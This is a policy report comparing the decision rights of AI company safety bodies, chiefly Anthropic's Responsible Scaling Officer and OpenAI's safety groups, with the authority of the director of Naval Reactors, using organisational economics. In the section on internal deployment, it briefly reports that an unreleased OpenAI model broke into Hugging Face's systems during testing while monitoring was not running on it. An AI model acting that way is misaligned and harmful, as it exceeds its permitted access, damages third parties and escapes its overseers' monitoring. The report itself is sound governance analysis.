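# Who can stop a frontier AI model: the decision rights of company safety bodies compared with the director of Naval Reactors

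## What is a decision right, and which bodies are compared?

A decision right is the recognised power to make, approve, block or reverse a particular kind of decision. At companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time), the decisions that matter most for safety are whether to train a model, let staff use it or release it to the public. Several of these companies have given a named official or a committee a formal role in these decisions, but the powers of these roles differ greatly and can't be reliably inferred from their titles.

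A company's safety official may read the test results for a finished model and think the company should not release it, while the chief executive disagrees. Who prevails depends partly on rules the company wrote beforehand and partly on other things, such as how much each of them knows about the model.

### The four steps of a decision

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked why large organisations survive when the people who make the decisions bear little of the financial consequence. They divide a decision into four steps. Initiation is proposing a course of action, ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation is carrying out the choice, and monitoring is measuring how well the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly. Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification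 and monitoring "decision control". They argue that surviving organisations of this type separate management from control, so that nobody has exclusive charge of both for the same decision. Auditors follow the same logic when they recommend that the person who bills customers should not also record their payments.

In the release dispute, a product team proposes to put the new model into the company's chat application. Someone with the authority to ratify the proposal approves or rejects it. If it is approved, engineers switch the model on. Later, someone monitors whether the team kept its promises about safeguards, and the findings affect pay and promotion. The safety official could have a role at any of these steps. If the official ratifies the proposal, the release cannot happen without the official's approval. An official who only supplies test results to the person who ratifies can object,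 but the release can still go ahead. An official who only monitors may change the next release but is too late to stop this one.

The board of directors is at the top of decision control. Management, led by the chief executive, runs the company day to day. The board, which shareholders usually elect, meets periodically and delegates most decisions. According to Fama and Jensen, boards always keep the power to hire, fire and pay the top managers and to ratify and monitor important decisions. A chief executive who rejects a safety official's advice may therefore still have to answer to the board. But the board depends on managers for much of what it knows, and Fama and Jensen thought it natural for a board's most influential members to be insiders.

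Their theory applies only partly to AI safety, because it explains how organisations protect people with a claim on the profits. A dangerous model could harm people with no claim on the company, and a board that controlled its managers perfectly on the shareholders' behalf might still approve the model's release.

### Formal and real authority

Written rules determine who has the right to decide, but someone else may control the decision in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control real authority, and attributes the gap between them to information.

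In their model a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose value neither knows at first. Each puts effort into finding out. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If she does not and the subordinate does, she accepts his proposal, because a project he favours is worth something to her on average and a blind choice could be disastrous. Her expected payoff is

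*u* = *E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − *g*(*E*)

Here *B* is the superior's profit from her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect when the subordinate chooses, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own investigation. The middle term covers the cases, occurring with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*, in which the subordinate has real authority even though the superior could reverse him every time.

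In a hypothetical case where *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, the subordinate in effect makes 72% of the decisions. If the superior raises *E* to 0.9 and the subordinate works as hard as before, the subordinate's share falls to 9%. In the model, the subordinate would also work less hard, because there is less point in learning about projects when someone else is likely to choose.

A chief executive with two days to absorb a long technical report is close to the first case. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are common at AI companies. So a safety committee with no formal power may still get its way on most releases.

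Aghion and Tirole's basic model has one subordinate, but in an open dispute over a release, the chief executive has at least two sources of advice, and the product team recommends the opposite of what the safety body does. A chief executive who has listened to both and formed a view no longer needs to defer to either. Real authority is probably weakest in this situation, so the formal rules deserve close reading even if people rarely invoke them.

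Conversely, an official with a veto who sees only what the product team chooses to share may end up approving everything. The veto could even lead the team to share less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the superior's tends to withhold information when the superior has the formal right to decide, for fear of how she will use it.

### Advising, approving, blocking and overruling

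Four powers cover most of what a safety body might hold, or might face from above.

| Power | What its holder can do | Effect on the release dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory role | Make a recommendation that the decision-maker may lawfully reject | The chief executive can release the model anyway |
| Approval right | Give or withhold an agreement without which the decision cannot take effect | The release waits until the official agrees |
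| Block | Prevent or halt an action without needing a superior's agreement first | The official can stop the release, including one already under way |
| Overrule | Reverse a safety body's decision, or go ahead despite it, with the authority to do so | If the chief executive holds this power over the official, the release goes ahead |

These powers can be combined. For example, an approval right that the chief executive can overrule provides only a delay and a written record, which may be worth having but will not stop a determined executive. Each arrangement also has a default outcome, which is what happens if the safety body says nothing or its members disagree. Normally, the action does not go ahead if the body has an approval right, but the decision-maker can proceed if the body only advises.

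"Review" is not in the table because it is an activity, not a power. A committee can read every test result, question the engineers and write a careful opinion that binds nobody. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model the framework covers, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and sends recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. The framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so it cannot hold up a release by staying silent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a different default in one case. The company's regular report on the risks of its models needs final approval from both the chief executive and a safety official, so on a plain reading it remains unapproved if either stays silent.

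A power to reverse a release is weaker than a power to withhold approval beforehand, even if both appear on paper to give the final decision. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate can start a project without permission and the superior can stop it later, but at some loss. The superior then steps in only when the expected loss from letting the project continue is greater than the loss from stopping it. For an AI model, the loss from stopping includes disruption to customers who have already built products on it. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot take them back.

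### Safety frameworks and the decisions they cover

Most of the company bodies' powers come from safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. The first version of Anthropic's framework dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, that version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. GovAI adds that such frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

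A company is largely free to rewrite its own framework, including the powers it gives its safety officials. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to promise to follow alone. Anthropic's chief executive and safety official propose changes, and the board approves them. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was also rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the provisions of the April 2025 version may not last.

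Within a framework, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its protection. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at High needs adequate safeguards, such as filters against misuse, before OpenAI deploys it. A model at Critical also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate at Critical, the framework calls for halting further development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the first model the company places at Critical, on the grounds that it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

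Whoever judges whether a model has crossed a threshold has a good deal of influence, because the rest of the framework follows from that judgement. A body with no say over a release could still shape it by deciding which rules apply.

Release is also only one of the decisions at stake. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. Constantin describes an incident that shows why this matters. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on it. Even an absolute veto over public releases would not have applied, because the model was not being released. Such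 a veto would not cover training either. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

### The bodies

This report compares the safety bodies of AI companies with the director of Naval Reactors, the joint US Navy and Department of Energy organisation responsible for the nuclear propulsion of American warships. The director has authority over every reactor in the Navy, which makes the post a rare case of one technical official with wide control over a dangerous technology inside an organisation with other goals.

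Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff who carries out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, the officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. This is the only one of the five company positions held by a single person.

OpenAI has two safety bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff leaders from across the company, works for management and assesses severe risks under the Preparedness Framework. The Safety and Security Committee is a board committee that oversees management, and OpenAI gives it the right to review leadership's decisions and demand reports.

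Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Responsibility and Safety Council of senior staff that reviews research, projects and models. Because the laboratory is part of a larger company, a dispute there can involve both its own executives and those above them.

Microsoft and OpenAI jointly set up the Deployment Safety Board to review certain model deployments. Unlike the other bodies, it has two parent companies, each with its own chief executive and commercial reasons to release models.

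### The questions for each body

The same seven questions apply to the director and to all five company bodies.

1. Which decisions does it cover? A body may have a say over public release and none over training or internal deployment.
2. Does the decision need its consent? This separates an approval right from an advisory role.
3. Can it act alone? A body that must first persuade a superior cannot block anything. For a committee, it also matters whether the chair can act without the other members, since a requirement of unanimity makes intervention harder.
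4. Who can overrule it? The answer may be the chief executive, the board, or someone outside the organisation.
5. Who appoints and removes its members? Fama and Jensen expected that only the board could in effect fire top managers, so that those managers could report on one another without fear of reprisal. A safety official whom the chief executive can dismiss has no such protection.
6. Who learns of a disagreement? A board with the power to reverse a release cannot use it if nobody mentions that the safety staff objected.
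7. What happens if it is silent? This includes the case where its members split evenly, or where the chief executive asks for an answer by Friday and the tests will take another month.

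## What can the Naval Reactors director decide, and who can overrule the director?

The director of Naval Reactors is in charge of the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants from design to the disposal of spent fuel. The director heads the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, which was operating 97 reactors in December 2024 (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). The director normally decides technical matters and has laboratories, inspectors and shipyard representatives to enforce those decisions. But two secretaries acting together can end the director's term, Congress sets the budget, and other officers decide where the ships go.

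### The legal basis

The director's powers come from Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan signed on 1 February 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982). An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and a later president can ordinarily revoke it. But in October 1984 Congress provided by statute that this order's terms "shall remain in force until changed by law" (Justia, *2012 US Code*, 2012). On a plain reading, only Congress can now change them.

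Congress has legislated on the order twice since 1984. In 1999 it created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside the Department of Energy, and placed the department's share of Naval Reactors within it. The 1999 act again kept the order in force until changed by law (official text on GovInfo). On 18 December 2025, Congress repealed the 1984 sentence and enacted nearly the same words as section 6102 of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces. This moved the provision without changing the director's powers. Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* reproduces the new section with the full order beneath it.

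The director's job description is much harder to change than a framework that a company can rewrite for itself. Neither the Navy nor the president can change it alone, but Congress can by passing an ordinary act.

### Appointment, term and removal

The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and may be a civilian or an active or retired naval officer. The Secretary of the Navy (acting through the Secretary of Defense) and the Secretary of Energy each appoint the director to their own department, with the president's approval. If the director is an officer, the president nominates them for the rank of four-star admiral. A civilian director's pay is set at the time of appointment.

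The order does not mention the Senate, but the director's promotion to admiral requires Senate confirmation. The current director, William Houston, waited about six months for confirmation after his nomination in May 2023. At the time, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*, Senator Tommy Tuberville was blocking all military promotions over an unrelated Pentagon policy on travel expenses. Houston took over in January 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Takes Over Top Post at Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, so a full eight-year term would last until January 2032.

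The director serves an eight-year term. NASA (2003), which studied Naval Reactors for safety practices the space agency could adopt, called this the longest chartered tenure in the military. The two secretaries can shorten or extend the term, but only if both agree. They need no particular grounds, and the order provides for no hearing or appeal.

The need for two signatures protects the director in a dispute with one department. A Navy Secretary angry about a delayed submarine would have to persuade the other department's secretary, who has less reason to care about the delay. It is weaker protection against the White House, because the president chooses both secretaries and can dismiss them. In November 2026 the Navy had only an acting secretary, Hung Cao (Seapower Magazine, *Acting SECNAV Appoints Rear Adm. Jonathan Rucker to Lead PAE Maritime*, 2026). An acting secretary may have less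 standing to refuse a president who wants to remove the director.

Hyman Rickover, who founded Naval Reactors and ran it for 34 years, never had a fixed term of this kind. He stayed on far past the normal retirement age through two-year extensions. John Lehman, Reagan's Navy Secretary, wanted him out, and Reagan did not extend his service again. Rickover left at the end of January 1982, aged 82, and the executive order took effect the next day.

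Rickover's removal shows most clearly the limits of the post's authority before the order. He had strong support in Congress and more experience of naval reactors than anyone else, but neither kept him in office. His superiors could remove him without reversing any of his technical decisions, simply by letting an extension lapse. The order's stated purpose was to preserve the structure and practices that Rickover's programme had developed. It gave his successors eight-year terms, which were more secure than any he had held, but a successor who wanted to stay as long as he did would need both secretaries to agree to more than one extension.

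### Two posts, two departments

The director holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Rickover held similar posts from the start, in the Navy and the old Atomic Energy Commission.

In the Navy post, the director supervises "all technical aspects" of the Navy's nuclear propulsion work, which covers the reactors in the ships, the nuclear work in the shipyards and the schools that train the crews. The director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, and has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy. The director's headquarters is also part of Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships.

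In the Energy post, the director directly supervises two laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls in New York State, as well as the land-based prototype reactors and a facility in Idaho that handles used fuel. When NASA studied the laboratories, they employed about 5,500 people and worked only for Naval Reactors. The director can ask either laboratory for an independent assessment of a technical question. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this makes the superior more likely to learn the facts, so the director depends less than most superiors on what subordinates propose.

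On the Energy side, the 1982 order had the director report to the Energy Secretary through an assistant secretary. Since the 1999 act, the director has also been a deputy administrator of the NNSA and reports through the agency's Administrator, with direct access to the Secretary (current text in PolicyRisk's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*). GovInfo's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* gives the Administrator authority over all the agency's programmes except the functions that the executive order assigns to the director, so the Administrator receives the director's reports but has no general authority over the work they describe.

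Serving two departments also lets the director take a dispute with one to the other. If the Navy presses for a shortcut, the director can go to the Energy Secretary, who shares responsibility for the reactors. The Navy Secretary would need the Energy Secretary's consent to end the director's term.

### From design to disposal

The order requires both secretaries to assign the director many functions. The table sorts them by stage and shows whether the director decides, approves or advises.

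| Stage | The director's role | Who else takes part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Decides | The laboratories propose designs, and the civilian regulator comments on new ones |
| Procurement | Decides what the equipment must do and supervises its purchase | Contractors place the orders, and Congress provides the money |
| Construction | Sets the requirements for nuclear work and supervises it | Shipyards build, and other Navy offices manage the rest of the ship |
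| Testing | Approves test procedures, and personally authorises a new reactor's first start-up | A joint group at the shipyard approves each step locally |
| Operating procedures | Decides | The laboratories draft them, and serving operators comment |
| Crews | Decides which officers enter the programme, and must agree to later assignments | The Navy recruits and assigns |
| Inspection | Sets the standards and enforces them | The ship's own commanders also receive the results |
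| Disposal | Decides how to handle reactors and used fuel | Another Energy Department office clears some old sites |

The director has more than an advisory role at each of these stages. The director's power comes closest to being shared in personnel decisions. The order gives the director "assistance and concurrence" in the selection, training, qualification and assignment of those who supervise, operate or maintain the reactors. Concurrence is a right of approval, so the Navy cannot put someone in charge of a reactor over the director's objection, but the director does not run the Navy's personnel system.

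The order barely describes how the director makes these decisions. NASA's report is more useful, but it is more than twenty years old. A Naval Reactors official also helped develop its factual sections and vouched for their accuracy, so the report is close to the organisation's own account of itself.

For a new reactor, headquarters writes the main requirements and sends them to both laboratories. One laboratory leads the design, the other reviews it, and headquarters approves the result. Later changes usually begin as a written recommendation from a laboratory. The laboratory must reach its view without first asking headquarters what answer it would like. A headquarters engineer then drafts a reply and circulates it to every specialist with a stake in the matter. Each must be satisfied that the action is sound, both in their own field and overall.

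The director gets a copy of the letter on pink paper at the same time. If the director questions the letter, it goes on hold, and the author and their section head usually have to clear it with the director before sending it. When engineers can't agree, the objectors write a dissent, and the director hears both sides, then decides or asks for more analysis.

The section responsible for reactor safety takes part in this process on the same terms as the other sections, with no special veto. Its head manages no reactor system and so has less reason to trade safety against cost. If the section can't persuade another section, the dispute goes to the director. A safety specialist at Naval Reactors is therefore in roughly the same position as a safety adviser at an AI company whose chief executive makes the final decision. The difference is that the director must by law be an expert in the technology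 and is personally responsible for its safety.

What happens if the director does nothing depends on the decision. A routine letter can go out once the specialists have concurred, even if the director never comments on the pink copy. But a crew cannot start a new reactor for the first time until the director personally authorises them to take it critical, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. That authorisation comes before the fifth of seven test phases, after a team from headquarters has examined the crew's knowledge. Of the director's powers, it is the closest match to an approval right over the release of an AI model.

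The director directly supervises the last phase, a trial at sea. This practice continues. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, Houston (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that he had led sea trials on two submarines in 2025 and taken part in a trial of the aircraft carrier *John F. Kennedy* early in 2026.

Naval Reactors pays its main contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, which gives them little reason to hurry. One of them, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buys the hardware except for the reactor core, which the Navy obtains through Bettis. Inspectors from a Defense Department contracts agency check the work of critical suppliers, but take technical direction from Naval Reactors instead of their own headquarters.

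Operating procedures change slowly. The laboratories usually draft new ones by revising those for earlier plants. Headquarters then reviews the draft with people who have recently operated reactors at sea, and may have a crew test a new procedure under controlled conditions before anyone else uses it.

The order also gives the director authority over a reactor's "ultimate disposition" at the end of its life, though others do some of the physical work. The Energy Department's environmental office recently cleared the Idaho site of the prototype that supported the first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, and returned the land to Naval Reactors. Houston put the programme's outstanding environmental liabilities at about $7 billion.

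### Crews and the Charleston cheating

Every officer who applies to operate a naval reactor interviews with at least two senior engineers and then with the director, who makes the final choice. Rickover began the practice, and Houston still interviews hundreds of candidates himself. The interviews take up a good deal of a four-star admiral's time, but they mean that the current director or a predecessor has met and accepted every officer who runs a reactor.

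The director's control over operators continues after they enter the program. Most must requalify every two years. A board of four to seven people also visits each ship annually, usually for two or three days, to set written examinations, interview the crew and watch them deal with simulated accidents. The board applies the director's standards and reports to both the ship's superiors and Naval Reactors headquarters, so neither can easily hide a bad result from the other.

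In 2014 this system failed at the Navy's nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, one of the places where the director's control is most complete. A sailor there reported that others were cheating on the exams that qualified them as instructors. Investigators concluded that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. By August the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors, and Admiral John Richardson, then the director, was answering publicly for the cheating.

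The director set the qualification standards and did not have to persuade a product team or a chief executive that people who cheated should stop running training reactors. The response was severe. But successive directors had held that authority throughout the seven years of cheating and had not used it, evidently because they did not know about the cheating. Inspections had missed it, and it was discovered only because one person spoke up.

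Naval Reactors works hard to keep the director informed. In NASA's account, heads of field offices and contractors speak privately with the director at least every two weeks. The captain of a nuclear ship writes to the director every quarter, and every month while the ship is in maintenance. If a problem is serious enough to count as an "incident", the captain or the head of the facility must report it directly to the director. These channels work best for equipment faults and honest mistakes, because people who are deliberately hiding something won't report it.

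### What a representative can stop at a shipyard

Naval Reactors has a representative at every public or private shipyard that works on naval nuclear plants. NAVSEA's *SUPSHIP Operations Manual (SOM)* (2021), the handbook for the Navy offices that supervise private shipbuilders, describes the role. The representative independently reviews all the yard's nuclear propulsion work and has free access to all of the yard and the Navy's supervising office. That office remains fully responsible for its own work and cannot rely on the representative's review instead.

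When NASA visited, the representative's staff at each yard numbered between about six and twenty. They monitor work in progress, usually unannounced and on any of the three daily shifts. A monitor who sees an unsafe operation can stop it. For lesser problems, the monitor files a deficiency report, and the manager in charge must identify a remedy. The monitor's power to block work applies only to an operation under way. The Navy's shipbuilding officials control the ship's overall contract and delivery date.

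Reactor testing in a new ship has a further safeguard, the Joint Test Group. Its members come from the shipyard, the local Naval Reactors office, the ship's crew and the laboratory that led the design. The shipyard's chief test engineer chairs the group, and the shipyard presumably wants to finish the ship. But decisions must be unanimous, so the chair cannot overrule the other members.

The group must agree unanimously to proceed, so one worried member can prevent a step. Any member, or anyone else a member's organisation assigns to monitor the plant, can also halt an operation at any time if they see an unsafe or potentially unsafe condition. The shipyard's own engineer on shift also has a duty to stop a test that is going wrong and ask the crew to make the plant safe.

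These powers let people who can see the work stop it at any hour, without waiting for an admiral in Washington. Starting a new reactor for the first time still requires the admiral's approval. A company could in principle make stopping easier than starting in the same way, without copying anything else about the Navy.

### Superiors, the fleet and Congress

The director has authority over a warship's reactor but not over the whole ship. The Chief of Naval Operations answers to the Secretary of the Navy for the use of naval forces, and approves changes to a ship's operational requirements after NAVSEA has taken on the work. The crew operates the plant under procedures that the director has approved. The order does not give the director a say in whether a submarine goes on patrol or enters dangerous waters.

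Technical decisions can still restrict what commanders do. Houston told the senators that if the Navy could not examine used reactor cores, it might have to limit current operations when problems arise. The director's technical authority is also limited to the propulsion plant. Other officials are responsible for hazards such as weapons accidents, and for SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for certifying submarine hulls against flooding.

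The order leaves unclear whether a superior can reverse the director's decisions on reactor safety. If the director refused to authorise a start-up and the Secretary of the Navy wanted the ship at sea, the Secretary could not give responsibility for reactor safety to someone more willing to approve it, because the order assigns that responsibility to the director and only Congress can change the order. But no clause makes the director's decisions final, and the director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, so a superior might be able to order the director to authorise the start-up.

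Replacing the director is the surer route. The Secretary of the Navy would have to persuade the Secretary of Energy to end the director's term, then find a successor with the required nuclear experience whom the president would approve. If the successor also refused, the Secretary of the Navy would have gained nothing. The president could apply more pressure than either secretary, because the president is commander in chief and can dismiss both of them. A superior can therefore overcome the director's refusal, but would probably not accept the time and publicity involved just to avoid an ordinary delay.

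Congress controls Naval Reactors mostly through money. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for Naval Reactors, with proposed wording that set aside $61.54 million of it for programme direction, which covers the federal workforce. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* is much more detailed. For example, it has a separate line for operating and maintaining the research reactor facilities, at $92.3 million, down from the $96.8 million Congress provided the year before.

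Houston's statement shows this dependence, since much of it argues for funds. Naval Reactors is building a large facility in Idaho to handle used fuel, and he told the senators that the project would stay on track only if he received the full amount he had requested. Congress can also demand explanations. In 2025 the House Armed Services Committee proposed a provision that would require the director, as deputy administrator, to assess the project. Legislators lack the expertise to judge a valve design, but they can withhold money from a programme or slow it, and a director who has lost their confidence has a serious problem whatever the order provides.

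### What outside reviewers can compel

The director of Naval Reactors approves designs, supervises the people who carry them out and checks the results. Fama and Jensen would have expected an organisation to divide those tasks among different people. NASA's report defends the arrangement on the grounds that Naval Reactors, by managing its own projects, can keep budget and schedule pressure away from decisions about reactor safety. The arrangement relies heavily on the director's judgement, which raises the question of who outside Naval Reactors can correct it.

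The main outside reviewers are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear power stations, and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts. Both use classified safety analyses to assess the reactor design for each new class of ship. In 2003 these were the only regular external assessments of naval reactor safety. They concentrate on new designs, so they leave out most of what happens in the following decades, including the quality of crew training and shipyard work.

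The NRC has power over a civilian reactor because the owner cannot operate it without an NRC licence. The Defense Department and its contractors are exempt from NRC licensing where the president so designates, and the departments of Defense and Energy have historically overseen their own reactors (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). The NRC and its committee therefore have only an advisory role on naval reactors. A director would find it awkward to ignore a serious warning from them, particularly if Congress heard of it, but the director would still make the decision.

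Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, spent 14 months in the early 1990s examining environmental, health and safety practices at Naval Reactors' laboratories and sites. It had unrestricted access to staff, facilities and records. It read more than 1,700 of some 12,000 reports of operating problems at the nine prototype reactors on land, and found mostly blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes during training. It also reviewed the programme's internal oversight, which included 919 formal audits of the laboratories by field offices over three years. The auditors told a House panel that they had found no significant deficiencies.

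This is the best outside evidence on how the director's inspectors used their authority, and it is favourable. But it covers sites on land and came two decades before the Charleston cheating. The auditors could also only report what they found. If they had found something alarming, Congress or the secretaries would have had to act on it.

State and federal environmental regulators can audit Naval Reactors in areas that the law has not assigned to it. Radiation is a large exception. The order makes the director responsible for setting and enforcing radiation standards for workers, operators and the general public, so the director is both operator and regulator for the hazard that most concerns people living near a naval base. Naval Reactors also writes some of the public reports on its own safety. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), all of Naval Reactors, prepared the programme's latest *Occupational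 Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, and Admiral Houston approved it.

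## What can Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approve or stop?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves important decisions to develop or release models, and shares some of that authority with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them and does not specify who can dismiss the RSO. Since February 2026, the policy has contained far fewer promises to stop work on a dangerous model, so an RSO who wants to stop one has fewer rules to rely on.

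### The officer's duties

Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The RSO gets two further powers from the rules on Risk Reports, the company's regular accounts of the dangers its models pose.

| What the RSO does | Type of role | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models | Approval | Anthropic does not define "relevant" |
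| Approves each Risk Report | Approval | The chief executive has to approve it too |
| Proposes changes to the policy | Advice | The chief executive also proposes them, and the board decides |
| Reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy | Advice | The RSO has no stated right to stop a contract |
| Makes judgement calls on what the policy means | Interpretation | The policy has no appeal procedure |
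| Judges whether a public Risk Report omits too much for outsiders to assess it | Interpretation | The chief executive or the board can reach the same finding without the RSO |
| Receives and deals with reports of possible breaches | Reporting | Staff can go to an executive who does not report to the RSO |
| Oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether it has enough resources | Management | The RSO has no stated control over budgets |

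The RSO also interprets the policy, so the RSO's authority depends heavily on how they read the word "relevant". An assertive RSO could read it broadly and insist on approving the start of a large training run. If a more deferential RSO read it narrowly, people outside the company might never find out.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, who was chief technology officer. Both men were co-founders and held the post alongside their technical jobs. Version 3.4 does not name the holder.

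As chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer understands the models and can't easily be misled about test results, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms he should have a lot of real authority. But he presumably also helps decide which models the company builds. Fama and Jensen would object that the same person is then proposing projects and approving them. The director of Naval Reactors also does both, but has no product to sell.

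### From testing to sign-off

Most of the procedure in the policy concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. The company's own specialists first test the models for several kinds of danger, including help with making chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and the automation of AI research. For each danger, they assess how much risk remains after safeguards such as misuse filters and protection against theft. They must also explain whether the models' benefits justify that risk.

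Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the RSO, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop or deploy models. Once they approve the report, they send it to the board with their decision and the internal feedback.

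Anthropic does not tie these reports to individual releases, so it can release a model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis. The policy does not specify who signs that analysis. The RSO's general duty to approve relevant deployment decisions presumably covers the release itself.

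Refusing to approve a Risk Report would also have limited effect. Most of the models the report describes are already in use, and customers would keep access to them. The refusal could make the company miss its own publication deadline. To keep a new model from the public, the RSO would need to refuse to approve its deployment as well as the report.

Risk Reports cover only some internal models. A model that only staff can use is included if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that carries out large-scale research with full autonomy always qualifies. Anthropic has 30 days after making the determination to publish an analysis, so employees may have been working with the model for weeks before it appears. The next full report must explain how the company decided to deploy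 the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review that models go through before internal deployment. But no clause of the policy specifically requires the RSO's signature at that stage or before training. The RSO's duties extend to "development" decisions, which should include training, yet the policy has no checkpoint that a training run must pass before it starts. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, a crew cannot start a new reactor without the director's personal authorisation.

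### If the officer and the chief executive disagree

If Amodei, the chief executive, wants to release a finished model and the RSO does not, the most natural reading of the policy is that the release has to wait, because Anthropic gives both of them the "ultimate determination" and provides no way to break a tie. Amodei might argue that the two only have to confer, and that the more senior person decides if they disagree. The RSO's authority to interpret the policy weakens that argument, but a ruling by the RSO on the RSO's own powers would probably not convince everyone.

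Amodei could also take the dispute to the board or look for a different RSO. The policy sets no term for the RSO, lists no grounds for dismissal and does not specify who appoints the RSO. Since the RSO is a member of staff, the chief executive can presumably replace them unless the board objects. The Naval Reactors director is much harder to remove, because two secretaries must agree to cut short the eight-year term. A co-founder such as Kaplan would be hard to remove without a public row, but an RSO hired from outside would not have that protection.

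The board also might not hear of the dispute. The chief executive and the RSO must inform it after they approve a Risk Report, but they don't have to when one of them refuses.

Employees are the main alternative source of information. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and the rest of the company's regular-clearance staff get a version with few redactions. Any employee can report a possible breach anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect those who do. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports and must be told promptly if an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. A complaint about the RSO's conduct goes to at least one board member.

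These channels would probably work if the chief executive released a model over the RSO's explicit refusal, since many people would recognise that as a breach. They would work less well if the RSO signed under pressure, because nobody would have broken a rule.

The RSO also has no stated power to halt something already under way. A Naval Reactors monitor who sees an unsafe operation in a shipyard can stop it on the spot. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent for a training run that starts to go wrong, or for a model that turns out to be dangerous a week after release. The RSO might well be able to stop either, but would have to persuade colleagues to do it.

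### How the promise to pause changed

The RSO's position was stronger when the policy had firmer rules. The first version, from 2023, contained the original promise to pause and required evaluations every three months.

A year later Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found several lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The explanation is reasonable and the company disclosed the lapses itself, but this was an early case of Anthropic missing a requirement and then relaxing it.

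The second version, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and gave the RSO more duties. It also required Anthropic either to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold or to have stronger safeguards in place. By 2025 the policy also covered what would happen if a model needed stronger safeguards before they were ready. Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level, so even the older rule did not always require a complete stop.

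Still, an RSO working under those versions could simply argue that the policy forbade the release because the safeguards were not ready. A chief executive who disagreed had to dispute the facts or break the company's published commitment.

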